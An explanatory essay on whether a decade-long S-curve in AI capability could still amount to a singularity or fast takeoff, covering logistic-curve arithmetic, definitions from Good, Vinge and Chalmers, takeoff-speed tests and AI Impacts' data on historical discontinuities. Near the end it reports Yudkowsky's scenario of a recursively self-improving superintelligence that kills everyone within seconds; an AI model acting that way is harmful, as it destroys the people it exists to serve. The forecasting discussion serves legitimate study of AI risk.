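# Can a decade-long S-curve in AI progress still be a dramatic, rapid change?

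## The question, and what "S-curve", "singularity" and "discontinuity" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when artificial intelligence, or some other technology, progresses so fast that the world changes radically. Writers have forecast one since the 1960s, often by extending a chart on which some measure of computing power or AI ability grows by a constant percentage every year. Critics reply that such growth eventually meets a limit and slows, so the rising line is only the lower half of an S-curve.

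The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), accepts this point but argues that it settles little ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He writes that every process runs into physical or practical limits, but the curve need not bend just when someone is studying it, and may bend only after AI has passed the level that people worry about. The two sides can therefore agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree about how high it goes and what happens to the world on the way up. If AI climbs steeply for about ten years and then levels off, whether that counts as a singularity depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what the word means.

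### Growth with a ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage each period, so it always takes the same time to double. An S-curve, also called a logistic curve, starts in almost the same way, climbs steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. Alexander's everyday example of an S-curve is an epidemic.

If one person in a town of 10,000 has an infectious disease and cases double every three days at first, about 100 people will have caught it by day 20, almost exactly as many as unlimited doubling would give. By day 30 the total is about 930, compared with 1,024 under unlimited doubling, because some of the people whom the infected now meet have already had the disease. Around day 40 the total passes half the town. This is the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, and after it each day adds fewer cases than the day before. By day 50 about 9,100 people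 have caught the disease and the curve is levelling off towards its ceiling of 10,000, whereas unlimited doubling would have produced more than 100,000 cases.

More than 8,000 of the town's 10,000 residents fall ill in the twenty days between day 30 and day 50. Everyone in the town knows the curve will flatten, but that doesn't provide hospital beds for the people who are ill.

The comparison with AI is loose in an important way, because a doctor can find the ceiling by counting the town's population, while AI forecasters know only some of the corresponding quantities, such as the cost of building a data centre. Alexander concedes that they don't understand others, including why larger models keep getting better at all. The ceiling for AI may be low or very high, and forecasters can't work out which just from knowing that one exists.

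### What people have meant by "singularity"

According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, people have used "singularity" inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers now seldom use it. The three meanings that matter most here are a runaway process, a limit to prediction and a mathematical infinity.

The idea of a runaway process comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966; later writers usually date the article to 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".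 This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. Good's definition doesn't specify a speed, and nothing in it becomes infinite.

The idea of the singularity as a limit to prediction comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and compared it to the rise of humans among the animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later sorted views of the singularity into schools of thought. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated the strong form of Vinge's idea with chess, noting that a person would have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. Other writers compare this barrier to the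 event horizon of a black hole, beyond which no outside observer can see. *The Technological Singularity* (2016) calls it a "discontinuity", meaning a break in humanity's understanding of its own existence.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops behaving regularly, for instance by growing past every finite number. Exponential growth never does this, because the quantity is finite at every date. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010) shows in *The Singularity* how AI might produce it in theory. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The sum 2 + 1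 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so speed would pass every finite level within four years.

*Models of Singularity* (2011), Anders Sandberg's catalogue of the word's meanings, includes infinite progress but says that few people, if any, find it plausible. The conditions for it are also demanding. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that singular growth requires the generation time, which is how long one round of the improvement loop takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

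### What a ceiling excludes

A ceiling excludes the infinity by definition, but it doesn't strictly exclude either of the other two meanings. If progress in the doubling example stops abruptly after ten rounds, speed has still risen 1,024-fold, in about a day and a half less than four years. People living through those years would hardly notice that the infinity was missing.

Good's explosion can likewise happen under a ceiling, if the ceiling is far enough above human ability. In Yudkowsky's account, the ascent produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it meets physical limits. Chalmers writes that physics probably forbids infinite speed or intelligence, but that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows, so both quantities could still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time. He thinks such a process is "similar enough that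 the name is not altogether inappropriate". Vinge came to a similar view of his own term, and his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* explains a singularity as a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily" one where anything becomes infinite.

The critics have a real argument if the ceiling is low. In 1993, Vinge described what the world would look like if no singularity came. Hardware would improve until engineers could no longer automate the complex work of designing it, and then the performance curves would level off. People would own some very powerful machines, but none that ever "woke up". He thought the period might look like a golden age, and also like the end of progress. So Vinge did count a flattening curve as evidence against a singularity, but only if it flattened before machines surpassed people.

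His horizon is harder to test against an S-curve. A ceiling on growth doesn't remove the horizon, because knowing that growth will stop does not tell a forecaster what society will look like at that level. A gradual climb may do more to weaken it. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the surviving part of an FAQ by the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s, points out that a limit to foresight should recede as people move towards it. Over ten years, forecasters would have many chances to revise their models, and they might see a little further each year. This helps only if they can revise their models faster than the world changes.

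The same FAQ offers another definition, which any S-curve meets. The argument is that technological progress feeds on itself but must slow as it approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so there must be a time when progress is fastest. That time is the Singularity, singular because it happens only once in human history. Anyone who holds this view would take "it is only an S-curve" as agreement. Yudkowsky objected that the definition has no argument attached to it, since nothing follows from progress being fastest at a particular moment. The objection seems right. Every S-curve has an inflection point, even one for sales of a kitchen appliance, and what matters is how steep the curve is there and how much else changes with it.

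### How fast Chalmers thought the steps would be

Ten years may sound too long for an "explosion". Chalmers set out the timing more carefully than most, using three levels of ability. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI "before long", AI+ "soon after", and AI++ "soon after" that, provided that nothing, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban, prevents each step.

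Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and that each "soon after" means within decades. He chose these figures to be conservative, adding that "within years" would not be unreasonable, that some people would say "within days" for the last step, and that the exact values are not too important. A climb from human-level AI to AI++ in a single decade would be faster than his argument needs. In a later reply to his critics, he again defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, a definition that doesn't involve infinity.

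The economist Robin Hanson found this timing too loose to be useful. In *When Is "Soon"?*, he argues that a word like "soon" means little until we compare it with another timescale that matters. A cancer that grows ten times faster than expected is no worse for the patient if the search for a cure speeds up a hundredfold. By this standard, ten years is neither fast nor slow in itself.

### Speed and smoothness

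Arguments about AI often conflate two separate questions, speed and smoothness. Speed is how much calendar time the change takes. Smoothness is whether ability passes through the intermediate stages or skips them. Forecasters use "discontinuity" to mean a jump well above the earlier trend, which they usually measure in years of earlier progress gained at once. This is a narrower idea than a "singularity" in the black-hole sense, and either could happen without the other.

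A change can be fast or slow, and either kind can be abrupt or smooth. The "hard takeoff" in Vinge's 2005 talk is fast and abrupt. Takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and Vinge imagined a hard takeoff lasting perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. The "slow takeoff" that alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts is smooth but still becomes fast, despite its name. AISafety.info cites it as an example of continuous growth that eventually becomes very fast.

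Falling birth rates are a slow, smooth change. Alexander notes that in many countries they have kept declining at a steady rate while United Nations forecasters kept expecting them to level out. The airspeed record is the best example in his essay of a slow change that came in steps. It rose over several decades through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, with a better generation replacing each one that reached its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last of them. The steps are not perfectly clean, because engineers also improved each engine gradually.

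Alexander uses Mount Everest to illustrate change that is both fast and smooth. Each point on its face is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away, so the mountain is continuous, but it is still too steep to ski down safely. An S-curve is continuous in the same sense. People who say that AI progress will follow an S-curve rule out a sudden jump in the plotted quantity, but they don't say how steep the rise will be.

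A smooth cause can also have abrupt effects. Water on a stove warms gradually and then boils. A reader commenting on an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point, that the rules by which a society coordinates can shift abruptly even though the underlying technology improves continuously. Kelly appears to have replied, agreeing and admitting that he had confused this older idea of a singularity, as a change of phase, with the intelligence explosion that might cause it. Neither gave a historical example, so the exchange establishes only that such a shift is possible.

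People who accept the ten-year S-curve can take three positions. Some call a steep climb to a high ceiling singularity-like, whatever the curve does afterwards. Others reserve "singularity" for a sudden break after which earlier experience no longer helps predict what comes next. A third group expects that if the curve flattens, AI will be an ordinary technology, perhaps as important as the internet, that societies adapt to as it spreads.

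*Singularity, part 2*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, presents an extreme version of the steep-climb view, without any infinity or sudden break. It uses "Singularity" for a rise in annual economic growth from roughly 5% to between 70% and 100%, spread over about a decade. The figures extend the pattern of the agricultural and industrial revolutions by one more step, which the essay calls a "shot in the dark", so they are more useful as an illustration of the view than as evidence for it.

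Hanson instead gives a reason to care about suddenness. If abilities rise gradually, he argues, neighbouring generations have roughly equal power and can settle their conflicts by familiar means, even if 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. A single machine that leaps ahead of everyone over a weekend would remove that balance. His argument assumes that neighbouring generations stay close in power, but a steep enough curve could drive them apart without any leap.

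The ordinary-technology view holds only if AI's abilities level off not far above what people can already do, or if AI spreads into daily life slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Progress can follow an S-curve without either being true.

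## The arithmetic of a steep S-curve

The formula for an S-curve has one number for how high the curve goes and another for how quickly it gets there, and neither depends on the other. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the formula in the 1830s as a model of population growth:

A(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

A(t) is the level of the growing quantity at time t, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. L is the ceiling. The midpoint, t0, is the inflection point, the date when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. The steepness, k, is the rate at which the quantity grows early on, before the ceiling has much effect. Doubling L makes the curve twice as tall, doubling k halves the time each part of the climb takes, and changing t0 moves the whole curve earlier or later.

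Ord writes the same curve as exponential growth minus a damping term. At any moment, the quantity A is growing at a rate of kA − kA²/L a year, where L is the ceiling. The damping term, kA²/L, cancels 1% of the exponential growth when A is 1% of the ceiling, half of it at half the ceiling, and all of it at the ceiling. The percentage growth rate therefore falls from the start, even though the amount added each year keeps rising until the midpoint.

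### A climb of ten years

A logistic curve approaches its floor and ceiling without reaching them, so measuring how long the rise takes means choosing two points on the curve. The usual choices are 10% and 90% of the ceiling, and the time between them is called the transition width. At the 10% point, L/A is 10, so exp(−k(t − t0)) must be 9. That happens ln(9)/k years before the midpoint, where ln is the natural logarithm. The curve is symmetrical, so it reaches 90% the same length of time after the midpoint. The width is therefore 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.39/k years.

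The width does not depend on the ceiling. In the town of 10,000 people where cases of a disease doubled every three days, k is about 0.23 a day and the width is about 19 days. In a city of ten million with the same disease, the width would still be about 19 days, but the wave would come about a month later because cases would need ten more doublings to approach the ceiling.

For a width of ten years, k is about 0.44 a year, so the early doubling time, ln(2)/k, is about 1.6 years. That is close to the 18-month doubling of computing capacity in Moore's law, a rule of thumb that Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* describes as having held for roughly fifty years. Starting from 10% of its ceiling, the curve reaches 21% after two years, 50% after five, 79% after eight and 90% after ten. The steepest year, which straddles the midpoint, adds about 11% of the total rise, compared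 with an average of 8% a year over the decade.

Measuring from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is a convention, and other conventions give the same curve a different length. *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (2026), by the transport researcher David Levinson, compares several rules for deciding when the steep phase of a logistic curve seems to begin and end. One rule picks the dates on which the climb is speeding up and slowing down most sharply, at about 21% and 79% of the ceiling. Another extends the steepest part of the curve as a straight line and picks the dates on which that line meets zero and the ceiling, when the curve itself is at about 12% and 88%. If a curve takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%, its steep phase lasts about 6.0 years by the first rule and 9.1 by the second. Levinson warns that people can mistake such differences in convention for real disagreement about how fast something spreads.

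The usual rule measures an S-curve from 10% of its ceiling to 90%, which is a ninefold increase whatever the ceiling or steepness. If AI capability followed this plain logistic curve and stood at 10% of its ceiling today, it would reach nine times today's level in ten years and never exceed ten times. People who expect AI to become thousands of times more capable must have a different S-curve in mind or think that AI is still very near the bottom of this one.

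### The same shape at different heights

One such curve is an S-curve in the logarithm of capability. A logarithm counts factors of ten, so the step from 1 to 10 is the same size as the step from 10 to 100. Capability starts from some existing level, multiplies slowly at first and fastest in the middle, then levels off. The transition width can still be ten years, and the steepest year adds about 11% of the total rise, but the rise is now measured in orders of magnitude. The table gives results for three heights and the time Moore's law would take to produce the same gain.

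| Total rise | Gain in the ten years from 10% to 90% | Gain in the steepest year | Time Moore's law would need for the ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude (tenfold) | about 6-fold | about 1.3-fold | about 4 years |
| Three orders (thousandfold) | about 250-fold | about 2.1-fold | about 12 years |
| Six orders (millionfold) | about 63,000-fold | about 4.5-fold | about 24 years |

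These three curves differ only in how many orders of magnitude capability rises. If each were plotted on a logarithmic axis scaled to its own total rise, they would coincide exactly. In the lowest curve, capability grows by less than a third in its best year, which is slower than the rate at which computers improved for decades. In the highest, it more than quadruples in a year and doubles about every five and a half months at the midpoint.

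Moore's law is also a reason not to treat a big multiple as dramatic in itself. Princeton CITP puts the growth in computing capacity over those fifty years at roughly ten-billion-fold, which is about a hundredfold per decade. A 250-fold rise in ten years is only somewhat faster. If it would transform the world when a hundredfold rise in computing did not, the reason must be what is growing or the level it starts from.

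### A short transition after a long approach

A plain logistic can also produce a large multiple increase in capability if it starts far below its ceiling. Suppose capability doubles every four months early on, so that k is about 2.08 a year and the transition width is about 2.1 years. If capability starts at a millionth of its ceiling, it reaches 10% of the ceiling after about 5.6 years and 90% after about 7.7 years. By the end of the tenth year it is within about 0.1% of the ceiling.

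Capability grows 100,000-fold in the 5.6 years before the transition and only ninefold in the next 2.1 years, but four-fifths of the total absolute rise happens in those last 2.1 years. Someone who has followed the curve from the start has nearly eight years of warning before it levels off, while someone who first notices it at 10% of the ceiling has about two. The first person could accurately describe the same events as a climb of most of a decade, and the second as a sudden change.

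For most of that climb, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. The percentage by which the logistic falls short of the exponential it started on equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, about 4.4 years into the example, the shortfall is 1%, and at 10%, it is 10%. Likewise, on day 30 of the epidemic, about 9% of the town had caught the disease, and the total was about 9% below what unlimited doubling would have produced.

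Bacteria in a laboratory behave in much the same way. Math Insight's *Developing a logistic model to describe bacteria growth* uses measurements of *V. natriegens*. An exponential fit the data well for the first 64 minutes, but at 80 minutes the population was lower than the exponential predicted, probably because the bacteria were starting to use up the resources around them. Measurements of AI progress are much noisier, so it is harder to find the bend by curve fitting before it is obvious.

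The ceiling's height has little effect on when the bend comes. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold adds about ten doublings to the climb, which take about 3.3 years at four months each. A forecaster who underestimates final capability by a factor of a thousand will therefore expect the bend only about three years too early.

The same arithmetic applies to the chart in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that labels one level of capability "High". If that level is a thousandth of the ceiling, a curve that doubles every four months crosses it 3.3 years before the midpoint. At that point the curve is only 0.1% below a pure exponential. The eventual flattening would make no practical difference to the crossing date unless "High" were close to the ceiling.

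Ord makes a similar point about faster-than-exponential growth. He writes that a model of such growth may fit for only a short time before some limit slows the growth, but if the plateau is many orders of magnitude higher, the model may still fit over a very large range of capabilities.

### Straight, exponential or S-shaped

Capability has no single natural scale, although these examples treat it as if it did, and the shape of its curve depends on the scale people choose. Ord illustrates this with chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings, whether they are humans or programs, gives the odds that one will beat the other. The ratings are logarithmic, and on the usual scale a lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, which means that their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have grown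 exponentially. Ord doesn't think it is clear which description is better.

Their chance of winning gives a third shape. A program that starts about 380 points behind a fixed opponent wins about one game in ten, ignoring draws. If it gains about 76 points a year, it wins half its games after five years and nine in ten after ten. Its chance of winning follows the ten-year logistic curve exactly, with k at 0.44. The curve then flattens because a win rate can't exceed 100%, but the program is still gaining 76 points a year and could go on to beat much stronger opponents.

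A ceiling on a chart may therefore come from the measure and not from the system. Every benchmark that reports the percentage of tasks a system gets right has such a ceiling. Ord describes the opposite case, in which the measure produces an infinity. If a system gets 100% of its answers right, the average time it runs between mistakes, another measure of reliability, becomes infinite, although nothing impossible has happened. He compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

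Ord applies the same caution to the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to track progress. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. He considers it somewhat like a time between mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability at any length, but it might still lack abilities the test doesn't cover, such as creativity or learning continually from experience.

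The choice of scale can also move the inflection point. Suppose the logarithm of capability follows a ten-year S-curve through the millionfold rise from the table. At the midpoint, capability is a thousand times its starting level. An analyst who works in orders of magnitude would say the climb is half over, while one who works in plain units would say it has hardly begun, because capability is at 0.1% of its ceiling. In plain units, the halfway point comes about 6.7 years later, when capability reaches half its ceiling.

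Some facts stay the same on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. If one system has a higher Elo rating than another, it also has better odds and a higher chance of winning. The date a program first beats a particular champion is the same on all three charts. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a specific thing therefore depend less on the choice of scale than forecasts of when a curve will steepen or bend.

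### The width of the chart

The same measure can look gradual or abrupt depending on how many years the chart covers. Exponential curves are especially misleading. The blogger amitp (2005) points out in *singularity is near* that they have no knee where slow growth suddenly becomes fast, though they seem to. Redrawing the chart at another scale moves the apparent knee, but it is always near the right-hand edge, so it always seems recent. If a quantity doubles every year, about 90% of its height on the chart comes from the last 3.3 years, whether the chart ends in 1950 or 2050. Kevin Kelly makes the same criticism of singularity forecasts in an essay on his website, The Technium, writing that the point at which an exponential appears to shoot up to infinity is always "just about now".

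An S-curve is different because widening the chart or stretching its vertical axis doesn't change the date of its inflection point. These changes do affect how steep the curve looks around that date.

On a chart 20 centimetres wide that covers 30 years, a ten-year transition takes up almost seven centimetres, and it visibly starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. If the chart covers a thousand years, the same ten years take up two millimetres. Nearly 98% of the total rise fits within the 20 years around the midpoint, or four millimetres, so the curve looks like a flat line, an almost vertical step and another flat line. On a chart of only one month at the steepest point, the curve climbs by less than 1% of its total rise and looks nearly flat.

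All of these charts are correct. The step on the thousand-year chart accurately shows how short a decade is compared with ten centuries, but it doesn't mean that people living through that decade experienced a jump. A historian can reasonably call the change sudden even if someone who dealt with it month by month would call it gradual.

### What a unit of capability is worth

The formula doesn't imply that equal steps on a chart matter equally. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his reply to Kelly, the inventor Ray Kurzweil discusses a network that doubled from 10 million nodes to 20 million, then to 40 million and 80 million. On a logarithmic chart these doublings look identical to the ones from ten years earlier, but he argues that their consequences were "profoundly more transformative". On his account, a technology can begin to change the world at some point during smooth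 exponential growth, even though nothing on the chart marks that point.

The value of a doubling can also fall. A chess program that wins 99% of its games against a strong human player has odds of 99 to one. If it improves until it wins 99.9%, its odds rise about tenfold, but the human, who was already losing almost every game, would hardly notice. An order of magnitude may therefore matter a great deal when it takes a system past an important threshold, and very little when the system is already far beyond the threshold or still far short of it.

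For intelligence in general, the problem is more basic than choosing units because, as Ord notes, people don't agree on what the quantity is. Benchmarks measure many separate skills without settling that question. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a measure of it would have to account for how much data or computing power a system used. Even people who agreed on that would still have to decide how much weight to give each skill. Changing the weights could reverse the ranking of two systems, in which case even the order of progress would depend on the measure.

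Measures of computing efficiency avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can count how much computation a task takes, but they do not show how much a more efficient system can do. Ord writes that a system with unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but that current methods might still fail where there is no clean way to rate the quality of an answer. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from training systems on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and he thinks performance may plateau on other tasks. If so, a millionfold rise in efficiency could greatly change mathematics and programming but have much less effect on work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

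## Tests of whether a transition is fast or sudden

People who argue about the speed of an AI takeoff often measure it differently. Some count calendar years, some count doublings of the world economy, and some look at how far a new system departs from the previous trend. A ten-year S-curve can be fast by one of these tests and slow by another, and some tests can give either answer depending on which quantity the curve describes.

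### Calendar time and economic time

The simplest test, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence*, is how long a takeoff lasts, meaning the time from roughly human-level AI to AI far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Ten years is on the border between moderate and slow. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, repeats Bostrom's classes but calls the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred "generally ambiguous".

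The ambiguity matters because the period Bostrom measures, from human-level AI to superintelligence, may cover only part of an S-curve. One example is the curve on which capability rises a millionfold, with a transition width of ten years. If AI reaches human level at the midpoint and superintelligence is a hundred times more capable, getting from one to the other takes about 3.7 years, which is a moderate takeoff. Capability grows only about 3% in the curve's steepest week, so a week-long takeoff would require the threshold for superintelligence to be about 3% above human level.

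In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Tobias Baumann objects to treating human-level AI as the start of the transition. He argues that AI's strengths are so uneven that a system able to match people at every intellectual task would be far ahead of them at most. Human-level AI would then mark the end of the transition. Baumann instead measures the transition width of AI's share of the economy, which is the time it takes to go from 10% of the world's economic activity to 90%. To check for acceleration, he suggests comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. On a ten-year logistic curve, each half takes five years, so the change shows no acceleration by this measure. In his takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson similarly measures the time from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them.

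Baumann also distinguishes physical time, which a clock measures, from economic and political time. The world economy currently doubles about every 20 years, so he counts growth of about 3.5% as one economic year. A political year is the amount that the relative power of people, institutions and values changes in an average year now.

Suppose that annual growth in world output climbs from 3% to 30% along an S-curve ten years wide. These are continuous rates, so 30% compounds to about 35% a year. Growth averages 16.5% over the decade, and output rises about fivefold. That increase would take about 48 years at the present pace, so the transition lasts 48 years in economic time but only ten in calendar time.

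In Baumann's terms, this makes the takeoff slower in economic time than on the calendar, because more happens during it. That description makes sense if the people who must adapt to AI speed up along with the economy, but Baumann notes that political change might lag behind a disruptive economic acceleration. If politics kept its present pace, institutions would have to absorb 48 years' worth of economic growth with only ten years' worth of political change.

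### Doublings of world output

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* classifies a takeoff by whether growth passes through an intermediate stage. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The fivefold decade is neither, because output doubles within four years but never within one. Even at the full 30% growth rate, a doubling takes more than two years. This is a gap in the test and doesn't make such a decade ordinary.

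The test can apply to the curve if the ceiling on growth is higher. The table compares the fivefold decade with two curves whose growth rate levels off at a continuous 100% a year.

| Growth climbs from 3% to | Transition width | First four-year doubling ends | First one-year doubling begins | Christiano's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 years | 2.3 years after the midpoint | never | none |
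| 100% | 10 years | 2.2 years before the midpoint | 1.3 years after the midpoint | slow |
| 100% | 2 years | 0.4 years after the midpoint | 0.1 years before the midpoint | fast |

On the middle curve, world output grows about 170-fold in ten years, but the takeoff is still slow. With the same ceiling, the takeoff would be fast only if the transition width were less than about 3.4 years.

These curves describe economic growth, and the answer can change if the S-curve describes AI capability instead. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part can grow smoothly for years while it is too small to affect the total, and then quickly come to dominate it.

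A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff at AI output roughly tripling every year. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. At that growth rate, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, which, with some ordinary growth in human output, was already enough to double the total.

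The millionfold S-curve crosses this threshold, because capability grows about 4.5-fold in its steepest year. If AI output rose in proportion to capability and matched human output around the midpoint, the first one-year doubling of combined output would begin when AI produced about 40% as much as people. No four-year doubling would have finished by then, so the takeoff would be fast in Christiano's sense. Output is unlikely to follow capability this closely, but the example shows that a ten-year climb in capability doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

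### Years of earlier progress

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts measure the suddenness of a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), they call a jump of ten to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of at least 100 years a large one.

For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 adds 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

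Suppose AI capability rises by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, or about 12%, before the millionfold S-curve begins. The middle 80% of the curve's rise is 4.8 orders of magnitude, which would take 96 years at the old rate. The S-curve covers it in a decade, so an analyst who measured capability only at the start and end of that decade would record an 86-year discontinuity, which is the 96 years of progress minus the 10 years that passed.

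An analyst who instead measured the same curve every year, updating the expected rate each time, would find no discontinuity. The steepest year adds about 0.66 orders of magnitude, only slightly more than the 0.63 added the year before. During the climb, one year's progress never exceeds the previous year's by more than about half, so capability is never more than about six months ahead of the latest trend.

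AI Impacts met the same difficulty with warships. It found eleven discontinuities of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing and steam warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts the *SS Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

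On the hyperbola, ship size became unlimited in the late 1860s. As far as Grace could tell, shipbuilders instead took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures. This is a small historical case of growth that appeared to be heading for a singularity but met a limit. The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure, so a record on one measure needn't have much effect on the world.

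### What AI Impacts found in technological history

The researchers collected inventions that people thought might have caused a jump, chose measures with usable historical data, and estimated the expected rate of progress at each point. They called a departure from the trend robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of that trend. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

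The researchers found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which equaled at least a century. These came from 63 events, but many of the earlier trends were too noisy or sparse for a jump to be remarkable. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such discontinuity. Because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat such figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

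The ten events include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental ballistic missile and nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, although it found no clear drop in the cost of a given explosive effect.

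Some of these jumps resulted from gradual progress. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached around 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough until 1919, and by then steady improvement had made them about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped. Grace thinks someone who followed the trends could have predicted the similar jump with ballistic missiles, which must travel extremely fast to cover such a distance at all.

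Other famous advances barely changed the existing trend. AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, or in the performance of particle accelerators. The two AI trends it examined were also smooth. AlexNet, an important advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. Computer chess ratings rose so steadily that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out.

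AI Impacts originally thought discontinuities were rare. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reported about five verified jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress, and called the arguments that artificial general intelligence would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". After a later count, Grace came to think large jumps were more common than she had supposed, though still not very common. On average, large and robust discontinuities account for about 14% of the progress in a trend.

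Grace's most relevant finding for an S-curve is that fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which a material can conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material raised it by 140 years' worth of progress, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect rapid progress afterwards.

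### Why suddenness might deserve its own word

People have a practical reason to reserve "singularity" or "fast takeoff" for a sudden break, as Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A sudden takeoff, unlike a gradual one, would come with little warning, and conventional opinion might still hold that transformative AI was thirty years away. Researchers would have to prepare their safety methods without testing them on comparable systems, and the first project to succeed would control what happened next.

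Using the same word for sudden and gradual takeoffs would obscure a difference in how to prepare for them. A gradual takeoff would let people test systems slightly below human level and involve governments before the danger became extreme. It would also leave the result to the usual competition between companies and states, with no single project in control. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff should therefore do more to build influence over government and corporate policy, while someone who expects a sudden one should concentrate on getting the technical details right in advance.

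Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether to expect a gradual or a sudden transition, beginning with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's economic test misses the scenario he expects, in which world output grows about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI kills everyone within seconds. He thinks earlier AI might be impressive, but that regulators and bureaucracies would keep it from doubling the economy. He notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay in getting it to people has little to do with technology.

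Yudkowsky's main argument is that smooth changes in a technology can have very uneven effects. He uses the example of a nuclear reactor, where the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. An AI that is slightly better at improving AI might pass a similar threshold.

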